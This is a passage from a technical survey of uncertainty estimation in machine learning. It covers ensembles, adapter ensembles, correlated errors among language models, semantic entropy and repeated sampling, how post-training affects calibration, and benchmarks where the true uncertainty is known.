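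*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021) uses this split to explain why ensembles predict well. Averaging over many members divides the procedural variance by the number of members but leaves the data variance unchanged. With ten members, the variance in this example would fall from 5 to 4.1, of which 4 would be data variance, which the spread among members can't show. The paper is an early draft that Huang, Lam and Zhang later replaced with a version needing fewer assumptions.

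### Comparing an ensemble with many training sets

Jiménez and colleagues tested these arguments on data from a curve they had chosen. The curve oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but very noisy on the right. They trained a deep ensemble of ten networks on a single dataset. They then drew 20 separate datasets from the same process and trained ten networks on each. They used the variance among these 200 networks as the reference because it includes both data and procedural uncertainty.

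The ensemble failed to learn the oscillations on the left. Its members' predictions still largely agreed there, and the members estimated substantial noise where there was almost none. With 100 training points, the ensemble's average deviation from the true curve was 0.147, which implies an average squared deviation of at least 0.022, but the average spread among its members was only 0.007.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 training points | Epistemic variance, 500 training points |
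|---|---|---|
| Reference (20 datasets × 10 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

Jiménez and colleagues attribute the ensemble's shortfall to the missing data uncertainty, and its estimates came much closer to the reference when they removed that component. This may not fully explain the shortfall, because procedural uncertainty was the larger component of the reference at almost every point, yet with 100 training points the ensemble's estimate was only about a sixth of the total.

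A test on New York taxi trips fits their explanation better. They divided 1.2 million records into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The reference variance was about 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data had a spread of 0.0083, close to the procedural part.

A bootstrap ensemble should capture some data uncertainty, because each member trains on a different random sample of the data. In the taxi test, its variance was 0.0082, no better than the deep ensemble's. The samples all come from one dataset, so they can't include anything missing from it.

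Jiménez and colleagues recommend using several methods, checking for bias separately on held-out data, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. But their own results show that the estimates are not always lower bounds. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation gave estimates far above the reference. With 100 training points, these estimates even exceeded 1, the largest variance possible for beliefs about a curve that stays between −1 and 1. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high estimates to the methods' failure to learn the curve. Even the deep ensemble's estimates were below the reference for only about 80% of the taxi predictions, so its spread is a lower bound on average but not for every prediction.

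Wizgall and colleagues' objection to averaging over training sets that the system never saw also applies to the reference. The reference leaves out bias too, so a method could match it perfectly and still miss an error that all 200 networks share.

### Why a poor estimate can still be useful

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information can be misleading even when a model is correct and its posterior is exact. They treat it as an estimate of how much the entropy of a prediction would fall with unlimited data. Suppose a learner has never seen a coin land and thinks every probability of heads is equally likely. The entropy of the next flip is 1 bit, and the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. Unlimited flips would remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 is correct as an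 average over all the coins the learner considers possible, but it may be far off for this one.

Mutual information is useful for deciding which data to collect next. In the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues discuss, choosing data by mutual information led to better models than choosing the cases with the highest total entropy, even though total entropy was usually closer to the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks how much the next observation will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is what a developer needs to know when picking the next few examples.

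Paplhám and colleagues found something similar when they used 14 methods to choose which images to label for a model that estimates ages. For every method, choosing images by the model's true regret gave better results than choosing at random. For ten methods, choosing by the method's own estimate was better still. An estimate can therefore help choose what to learn next even if it doesn't accurately measure how wrong the model is. The components of uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. In the experiment with the oscillating curve, procedural and data uncertainty were strongly correlated, so an ensemble's spread could show where more data would help even though it understated the uncertainty there.

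### Ensembles of language models

Training a large language model five times from scratch is too expensive for most researchers. Many instead freeze the weights of one trained model and train several small add-ons called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

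*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical ensemble of five rank-8 adapters that differ only in their random seeds. The five adapters in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) each have their own bootstrap sample of the data, learning rate and choice of which weights to adapt, but the experiment didn't separate the effects of these differences. Researchers can measure the adapters' disagreement at each token by computing the mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) notes that most tokens in computer code are routine, such as brackets and indentation, and the adapters trivially agree on them. An average over a whole program can therefore hide a serious disagreement at one important token.

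*Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) states that adapter ensembles provide much of the accuracy and calibration benefit of full ensembles. But the adapters all use the same frozen model, so they share any of its mistakes that their own training data doesn't correct.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of a model's reducible error can be detected from disagreement among ensemble members. They divide this error into a visible part, the amount by which pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss, and an invisible part, the error of the pooled prediction. For the five models that give 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 for 1961, the average penalty under the logarithmic score is 1.59 bits, whether or not 1961 is right. The pooled prediction of 0.5 has a penalty of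 1 bit, so the visible part is 0.59 bits and the invisible part is 1 bit. If all five give 0.9 and the year is wrong, the penalty is 3.32 bits and all of it is invisible.

The part of the error that disagreement reveals and the part it misses both shrink as models grow, but the visible part shrinks more slowly. In one family of models that differed only in their random seeds, the fitted trends imply that ten times as many parameters would reduce the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%, so disagreement would reveal a growing share of the error. The size of that share is uncertain because nobody knows how much of the loss on ordinary text is irreducible, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a range of estimates.

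In a family of small models that predict text one character at a time, disagreement changed little once training passed a moderate length, though one might expect a measure of missing knowledge to keep falling with more training data. Disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical notation and computer-checked proofs, as it should be if the models know less about these.

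Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained models that shared part of their training before branching off. The later the models branched, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a regular pattern. They conclude that adapter ensembles, which branch off after all of the original training, have a limitation beyond the errors that members of any ensemble share. The same applies to Bayesian methods that explore only the neighbourhood of one trained network.

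### Models that share their mistakes

Using models from different companies avoids a shared starting point, but the companies train on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, using answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

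Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Shared training is probably not the only reason models make the same errors. Question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so even unrelated models would choose them more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, especially among accurate models, because two models that both give the right answer would be marked as making the same error.

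Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models share errors. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, this falls to 90%. If they also tend to miss the same questions, so that both are wrong on 20% of all questions instead of 9%, it falls to 83%.

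Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overstates the accuracy of weaker models. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it marks their right answers as wrong when its own answer is mistaken.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only 15%, versus 53% if the correlation were 0.2. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both give 50% for a fair coin make the same error on every toss. The comparison with people is also rough,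 because the human figures come from different questions.

### A larger model as the reference

Another approach compares a model with a more knowledgeable one. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) wanted to separate ignorance from variety in wording, as Johnson and colleagues did with the digits of π, but in ordinary text. If a model gives "Finland" a 5% probability in a sentence about where the lake Vänern lies, it probably doesn't know the answer. But a model may know a great deal about Sweden and still give "lakes" 5% after "Sweden has beautiful", because many other words would fit.

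Researchers took tokens where a small model, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, was uncertain, and checked what a larger version predicted. If the larger model was nearly certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic, because the answer was evidently knowable. They put the remaining tokens in a second class, meant to represent text that is inherently hard to predict.

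Ahdritz and colleagues then trained simple probes to predict these labels from the small model's activations. Small and large models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens, so the researchers compared only tokens on which the small model had similar entropy. They also balanced the labels for each preceding token, so that the probes couldn't rely on clues such as a full stop. The probes were almost perfect on Wikipedia articles and also worked well on computer code and foreign-language text that they had not trained on.

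They also tried a test that needs the larger model only for grading. It resembles the peeking method of Johnson and colleagues, but the model is shown its own guess instead of an independent answer. The researcher completes the sentence with one of the model's guesses, places it before the original sentence and asks for the missing word again. The model should copy the guess if it treats the missing word as having only one right answer, and be less influenced if it is choosing among many suitable words. On LLaMA models, the test had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for entropy alone. It failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat whatever they had seen.

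The labels depend on the larger model's knowledge. If neither model can determine whether the painter was born in 1961 or 1964, the method will treat the small model's uncertainty as a property of the text. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using a still larger model, which would help only with facts that appear in the training text.

Memorisation causes the opposite error, making an arbitrary choice look like a knowable fact. A larger model that has memorised a passage may be certain of the next word even where the writer could have chosen many others. Ahdritz and colleagues reduced this risk by training the probes mostly on Wikipedia articles too recent to be in the models' training data. The test also misses mistakes that both models make with confidence, because it covers only tokens on which the small model is uncertain.

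Later in 2024, Ahdritz and other colleagues developed higher-order calibration, which replaces the larger model with several independent labels for each input. Researchers have continued to use reference models where such labels are unavailable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the reducible error in each context by measuring how far the predictions of an ensemble's members were from those of a reference model. Disagreement again tended to reveal a larger share of this error as model size grew. This result doesn't depend on an estimate of the irreducible loss, but the method misses any mistake that the reference model shares with the ensemble.

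## What do repeated samples from one language model measure?

Asking one model the same question ten times takes far less computation than training five models. In the painter example, six of the ten answers were 1961. Suppose three of the others were 1964 and one was 1959. Measuring the 60% share for 1961 requires no answer key or access to the model's internals, so anyone who can use a commercial chatbot can do it. Researchers hope that a low share will identify guesses, since a model that hasn't learned the year should give different years on different attempts.

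### From ten answers to a number

The researcher sends the same prompt K times in separate conversations and compares the answers by meaning. Yona and colleagues define a model's confidence in an answer A by how many of the sampled answers A₁ to A_K contradict it:

conf(A) = 1 − (1/K) Σ [A contradicts Aᵢ],

where the bracket is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. For 1961, this gives 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, the sampled agreement. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, apply the same formula to each sentence in a response, and have a second language model judge whether each sample contradicts the sentence.

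Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, an older measure, in 2023. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect false answers. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, in which a small auxiliary model checks each pair of answers, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of samples in group k.

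The painter samples have a semantic entropy of 1.30 bits (using base-2 logarithms). If all ten answers had been 1961, it would have been 0. Unlike sampled agreement, which describes a single answer, semantic entropy describes the whole set. If the other four answers had all been 1964, the entropy would have been 0.97 bits, and if they had been four different years, it would have been 1.77 bits, although the sampled agreement for 1961 is 60% in both cases.

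The two measures also treat vague answers differently. Suppose one of the six answers in favour of 1961 had been "in the early 1960s". That doesn't contradict 1961, so the formula still gives 60%. But it doesn't imply 1961 either, so the entropy method puts it in a group of its own, and the share of the 1961 group falls to 50%. "I don't know" doesn't contradict any answer, so if a model said 1961 twice and "I don't know" eight times, a judge who applied the formula literally would report a confidence of 100%.

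Wang and Zhang tested nine ways of comparing five samples per question, using four models and three sets of open questions. The methods' average AUROCs ranged only from 0.76 to 0.78, but the choice of method mattered more in some cases, such as GPT-5-mini answering questions about a passage, where the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.76. Methods that check whether answers imply or contradict each other did slightly better on average than those that measure general similarity of meaning. Wang and Zhang suggest this is because two very similar answers can still disagree about a date or a name.

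### How the settings change the result

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If 1961 is the model's answer 60% of the time in the long run, the share measured from ten samples has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15. In a third of such tests, 1961 would come up at most four times or at least eight times. Even unanimous samples can be misleading, because an answer that the model gives only 55% of the time will come up every time in one out of 20 five-sample tests.

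The share of the most common answer is also too high on average. If a model is evenly split between two years, the year that comes up more often will average about 62% of ten samples. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) analyses a related average over m questions with n samples each, and bounds its squared error by terms proportional to 1/m, 1/n and 1/(mn). Because of the 1/n term, asking more questions can't make up for taking too few samples of each.

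Repeated samples also depend on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the software draws each token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are only two options for the next token, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the likelier one comes up 60% of the time at temperature 1, about 69% at temperature 0.5 and about 55% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the likeliest token.

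Many researchers also use a setting called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach at least a set total, and discards the rest. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, uses a top-p of 0.8 (a total of 80%) and a temperature of 0.7. Suppose the choice between two years depends on one token, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The temperature raises the 75% to 83%, which is above the 80% cutoff, so top-p discards the other token. Every sample will give the same year, although the other year has a 25% probability before these settings are applied.

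Changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter can also change the answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options in 48 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions and took 50 samples for each ordering. The content of the most common answer stayed the same in every ordering for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Some of the agreement between samples on a letter is therefore due to the option's position.

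Reasoning before answering can make a model's wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the models made fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten combinations of model and question set. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51%. The increase also appeared when the comparison included only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, in all nine combinations with enough such problems, so the change in which problems it got wrong doesn't explain the result.

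### Mistakes that the model repeats

When a researcher asks a model the same question again, the weights stay the same and only the random draw changes. If the model has learned a wrong year and gives it 98% of the time, all ten samples will agree on that year in about four tests out of five. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) says that methods that compare samples are suited to finding arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, but miss errors that the model reliably repeats.

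Such errors are common on difficult questions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in all eight samples for 82% of one set of financial questions. That answer was wrong for 19% of all the questions, so nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate overall, but it was unanimous much less often, and it was unanimous and wrong on only 5% of the questions. The sampling settings probably raised these numbers, since they can make every sample agree even when the model gives the answer a probability of only 75%.

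Ding collected 265,000 samples from 53 participants in a graduate course, who ran models of the GPT-4.1 family on science and mathematics questions at temperature 1, with 50 samples per question in each run. Agreement among the samples always predicted whether the most common answer was right, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. A few of the answer keys seem to be faulty, which would make the 48% figure too high.

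A smaller test of newer models used ten samples for each of 48 science questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less self-consistent, but it was wrong on only 20% of the questions where it reached 80% agreement.

A model can also repeat a mistake on a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly every time when they asked it plainly. They then added a harmless introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and looked for questions that the model now got wrong. They classed 10% to 40% of these wrong answers as certain, depending on the model and on whether they measured certainty by semantic entropy or another method. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used 56 introductions and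 found a range of 9% to 43%.

The bar for calling an answer "certain" was sometimes low in these experiments. The researchers used whichever threshold best separated right answers from wrong ones, and for one model it was a probability of only 50% for the first token. But the certain errors weren't just noise, because they occurred on the same questions under different introductions far more often than chance would predict. The results also show that agreement among samples depends on the prompt as well as the model. The same model's samples can all give the right answer with one wording and nearly all give the same wrong answer with another.

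### How post-training narrows the answers

There is some reason to expect sampled agreement to match accuracy in a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This is a proper scoring rule, so if 60% of the relevant texts say 1961 and the model can't tell which kind of text it is continuing, it does best by giving 1961 a probability of 60%. That probability matches accuracy only to the extent that the share of texts giving an answer matches the chance that the answer is correct.

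Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and people's preferences between answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions, and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Qwen3-8B gave 50 such answers before post-training and 1,768 afterwards. The other four models gave 10 to 20 times as many after post-training as before.

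Part of the increase came from the chat formatting that developers wrap around a user's question. Huang and colleagues removed this formatting from three post-trained models and still found 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as in the base models. They conclude that the change in the weights accounts for most of the increase. Their counts support this only for Mistral-7B, and narrowly. For a Llama model, confident errors rose from 18 in the base version to 637 with chat formatting, but only to 108 without it, so removing the formatting eliminated about 85% of the increase.

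Huang and colleagues then took ten samples for each question that a model had answered confidently but wrongly, using a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. For 68% of these questions, the post-trained models repeated the same wrong answer. Much of this repetition follows from the settings, because at a top-p of 0.9 the software always picks a token that has a probability of 90% or more, so it will pick that token again in the same context.

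They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones, which is hardly better than chance. But Wang and Zhang got AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 from two post-trained Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, one of the question sets that Huang and colleagues used. Wang and Zhang sampled at temperature 1 and had the models reason before answering.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They found that post-training generally made sampled agreement and token probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worsened their calibration.

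If post-training mainly sharpens the model's probabilities, it can make calibration worse without harming discrimination. For a choice between two answers, sharpening equivalent to a temperature of 0.5 would turn 60% into 69% and 90% into 99%. If the original percentages were right, the new ones would be too high, but their order would be the same. With stronger sharpening, nearly every question would produce ten identical answers, so the order could no longer be seen in the samples. Sampling at a higher temperature might then recover some of the lost information.

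### Token probabilities and probes

Token probabilities are another way to measure a model's internal confidence. When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option, ten samples at temperature 1 give only a noisy estimate of a probability that software can read directly. This may be why Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities worked best on multiple-choice questions, with sampling second. In a smaller test with free-form answers, where token probabilities also depend on how the answer is worded, the average token probability was worse calibrated than the models' hedging words.

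When a model reasons before answering, repeated samples also cover other lines of reasoning it might have followed, unlike the token probabilities in a single answer. Althoubi found that in one 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the answer's tokens predicted a right answer when reasoning was off but a wrong answer when it was on.

No method is best in every test. On 50 science questions, Ding found that GPT-4.1 mini's sampled agreement had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for its stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the differences were well within the margin of error. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement with three extra samples was the weakest signal for both a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model. All three extra samples agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's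 nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With only three samples, however, an answer that a model gives just 60% of the time would still get unanimous agreement in about a fifth of tests.

Combining repeated samples with stated percentages can help. Wang and Zhang asked models five times for an answer and a percentage, then averaged the percentages for matching answers. With the simplest prompt, this raised the average AUROC to 0.81, from 0.72 for a single stated percentage. The combined method also had a higher average than any of their methods that only compared samples.

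Probes of a model's activations might find errors that repeated samples miss. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of error by converting each layer's activations into the token the model would have produced at that point. Confident answers emerged in much the same way whether they were right or wrong, settling only in about the last 15% of layers. But this technique shows only which tokens are likely at each layer, whereas a trained probe can use any pattern in the activations. In *HACK*, probes that Simhi and colleagues trained on confident errors did 1% to 5% better against such errors than general-purpose methods.

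Such a probe learns from examples labelled right or wrong, so it estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, rather than how likely the model is to repeat it. If the painter model always says 1964, the chance that it repeats its answer is 100%, but a good probe should give the answer a low score.

### An uncertainty that researchers can observe

Yona and colleagues argue that a system should aim to report the first of these quantities. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. By this standard, the painter model's stated confidence should have been about 60%, so 90% was an overstatement regardless of when the painter was born.

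They argue that this goal avoids the problem of unobservable truth. A model's weights determine how likely it is to give each answer, so the target can be computed from the model itself. The model has to detect that its confidence in the answer 1961 is 0.6 and express this in words, whether or not 0.6 is the right confidence given the facts about the painter. A researcher can check the statement without an answer key, and can make the check as precise as they like by drawing more samples. Going from ten samples to 1,000 reduces the standard error from about 15 percentage points to 1.5.

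However, someone who asks for a birth year usually wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, not whether the model would repeat it. A model that has firmly learned the wrong year would meet the new standard by saying that it is certain, which would leave the user no better protected than before.

Yona and colleagues accept that this can happen. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. They see the two goals as complementary, because developers can keep teaching models more facts while also training them to express the uncertainty that remains. They compare trusting such a model to trusting a doctor who doesn't know everything but clearly separates a firm diagnosis from a guess.

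This is a good answer when most errors come from guessing, because users will know which answers to check if the model marks its guesses. It is weaker when models repeat their errors. If nearly a quarter of unanimous answers are wrong, as with Qwen3-8B on the financial questions, a model that accurately reports its certainty will often mislead users. Yona and colleagues also note that post-training damages the uncertainty signals in base models, and they call for methods that preserve these signals. Without such methods, a model could faithfully report confidence that its training had inflated.

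The uncertainty that repeated samples measure also depends on the sampling temperature. If a model's probabilities for two answers are 60% and 40% at temperature 1, a faithful report of the more likely answer's probability is 60% at that temperature but 69% at temperature 0.5. One natural choice is to use the settings of the user's system, because the report then describes answers the user could actually get by asking again. But at temperature 0, a model would give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so it could faithfully claim to be certain of everything. Fixing the temperature at 1 avoids this, but the report then describes answers that a user with other settings might never see.

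A researcher can also observe this uncertainty more easily than the model can. The researcher can compare all ten answers, while the model normally states its confidence after producing only one and would have to predict the other nine.

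## How do the estimates fare where the true uncertainty is known?

Researchers need cases where they know the true uncertainty to test whether ensembles, repeated samples and other proxies measure it. They can generate outcomes from a process they designed, ask many people to label the same item, or find questions with several valid answers and work out how often each answer should occur.

### Drawing the truth from a known prior

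Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs of 13 real datasets, such as chemical measurements of white wines, and replaced the real outcomes with generated ones. For each task, they drew a random function from a prior, used it to set the true mean outcome for every input, and added noise of known variance. They gave the 17 methods they tested only a sample of inputs and noisy outcomes.

Wizgall and colleagues then updated the same prior on the same sample to get the reference posterior. This posterior is correct because they used the same prior both times. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair and two-headed coins, and someone draws a coin, tosses it twice and gets two heads. The posterior probability that it is two-headed is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%. If many people repeat this, the coin will be two-headed in 80% of the cases with two heads. A statistician who wrongly believed that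 90% of the coins were fair would calculate 31%, and the results would show that this was too low.

For some priors, software can only approximate the posterior, so the reference posteriors could still contain errors. As a check, Wizgall and colleagues tested the posteriors' 90% intervals and found that they contained the true value about 90% of the time.

The tasks used three kinds of prior: Gaussian processes (random functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values), sums of decision trees, and small neural networks. Combining these with four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing training inputs gave 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks.

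The main measure was the rank correlation between a method's estimates and the true values, which is 1 if the method puts the inputs in the right order. The methods' average correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, defined as the epistemic part of posterior risk. Rank correlation ignores scale, so a method could score 1 even if every estimate were a tenth of the true value.

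Every method's epistemic estimates tracked the variance of the reference posterior better than they tracked posterior risk, which also includes the method's own bias. They tracked regret poorly, but this is partly unavoidable. Suppose a forecaster has the correct posterior for two sites, and it is bell-shaped and twice as wide at one site as at the other. If the errors are independent, the site with the wider posterior will have the larger regret only about 70% of the time.

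The methods also had trouble separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The two should be somewhat correlated, because noisy readings reveal less about the true mean. The true aleatoric uncertainty and the reference posterior's variance had an average correlation of 0.42, but the two estimates from one method, NGBoost-NIG, had a correlation of 1.00. NGBoost-NIG calculates its epistemic estimate by dividing its aleatoric estimate by another output, which evidently varied too little to change the order of the estimates.

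SNGP-Het, one of the two best methods, produced estimates that had a correlation of 0.65 with posterior risk, compared with 0.38 for a similar method called deep kernel learning. Both attach a Gaussian process to a neural network's learned features. An ordinary network can give unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, in which case the Gaussian process assigns them the same uncertainty. SNGP-Het uses spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and helps preserve distances between inputs. Adding spectral normalization to four other methods that rely on a single network's features raised their correlations by 0.10 to 0.11. It didn't help deep ensembles, whose estimates come from disagreement between networks.

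These results depend on Wizgall and colleagues' choice of priors. Tree-based methods had an average rank of 9.0 when trees generated the ground truth, and 12.8 otherwise. But the three best and two worst methods were the same under all three priors, so the choice of prior matters more for the middle of the ranking. It is less clear whether real outcomes resemble draws from any of these priors.

### Red wine as a test of uncertainty

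When the true uncertainty is unknown, researchers often judge epistemic estimates by novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection. They train a model on one kind of data and check whether its epistemic uncertainty is higher on another kind. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and measured how well the epistemic estimates separated red wines from white wines held out of training.

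The methods ranked similarly on this test and in the main benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But the test was easy, because red wines are chemically so different from the training data that distance from that data, without any model, separated them with an AUROC of 0.98.

Wizgall and colleagues then kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The correlation between the rankings fell to 0.28, and to about zero when they defined epistemic uncertainty as posterior variance. The deep ensemble rose from sixth place to first, with an AUROC of 0.67. VLGP, the other leading method in the main benchmark, fell to 0.53, close to chance.

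In this harder test, on the tasks with an exact reference posterior, the true variance (that of the reference posterior) was 1.36 times as high for the red wines as for the white ones. The true variance separated the two colours with an AUROC of only 0.643, and the ensemble did equally well, at 0.645. Among the white wines, however, the ensemble's correlation with the true variance was 0.37 after adjusting for distance, compared with 0.90 for VLGP. A method can therefore detect novelty as well as the true variance does and still track uncertainty poorly on familiar kinds of data. The test is small, though, with about 134 wines of each colour.

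### Why proxy tasks favour different estimates

Paplhám and colleagues explain such disagreements by working out the best possible score for each task. The ridge and the bay from the earlier forecasting example, with two more sites, show how these scores differ:

| Site | Noise variance | Regret | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed ridge | 9 | 1 | Many training readings |
| Sheltered bay | 1 | 4 | Many training readings, but a poor fit; no similar sites |
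| Remote island | 1 | 0 | No training readings from anywhere similar |
| Inland plain | 1 | 2 | Few training readings; 100 similar sites |

- **Abstention.** The best score is noise plus regret, so the system should again decline the ridge.
- **Regret.** The system should again hand the bay to someone who knows the true mean.
- **Novelty detection.** The best score is the ratio of how common an input is in the new data to how common it is in the training data. It picks out the island, even though the forecast there is perfect, because the ratio doesn't depend on the forecasts or the outcomes.
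- **Active learning.** A developer who can buy one more reading should choose the one that most reduces the retrained model's error across all sites. If a reading from the plain would halve the regret at all 100 similar sites, it would save 100 in total, while a reading from the bay could save at most 4.

A perfect measure of regret would therefore lead to the wrong choice in three of these four tasks. Developers usually can't compute the best score for active learning exactly, because it requires retraining the model for every candidate and every possible label.

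### Fourteen methods on images with many labels

Paplhám and colleagues tested whether these differences matter in practice, using images that several people had labelled. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. The eight DCIC datasets cover subjects such as plankton and microscopy. APPA-REAL contains people's guesses at the age of each face.

The distribution of people's labels served as the true probabilities. If 90% of annotators call an image a cat and the model gives "cat" 55%, its regret under the logarithmic score is 0.29, using natural logarithms. If the loss only counts wrong labels, the regret is zero, because the model still chooses the most common label. On CIFAR-10H, the choice of loss also changed how methods ranked by regret, with correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 between rankings under different losses.

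The table shows how well the ranking by regret agreed with the rankings by other tasks. The DCIC figures are medians over the five datasets where the regret ranking was reasonably stable.

| Images | Regret, different random seed | Novelty detection | Active learning | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18 (similar images), 0.04 (very different images) | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
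| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.64 (similar images), 0.47 (very different images) | −0.08 | 0.92 |

With only fourteen methods, a correlation below about 0.54 could easily be due to chance. Most of the correlations with novelty detection and all of those with active learning are below this level.

The agreement with novelty detection is weaker than in the easy wine test. One likely reason is that half of Wizgall and colleagues' tasks had no training data from the outermost fifth of the inputs. Measuring distance from the training data would help a method on those tasks and on the red wines. Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on ordinary test images, where distance may matter less.

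Abstention is the exception because, on CIFAR-10H, a model's total expected loss and its regret had a correlation of 0.99 across images, so a method that ordered the images well for one task also did so for the other. Training a network on all the annotators' labels, instead of one label per image, can weaken this correlation, because the network's remaining loss then comes mostly from disagreement between annotators. On one dataset of tree images, this lowered the correlation between the abstention and regret rankings from 0.98 to 0.25.

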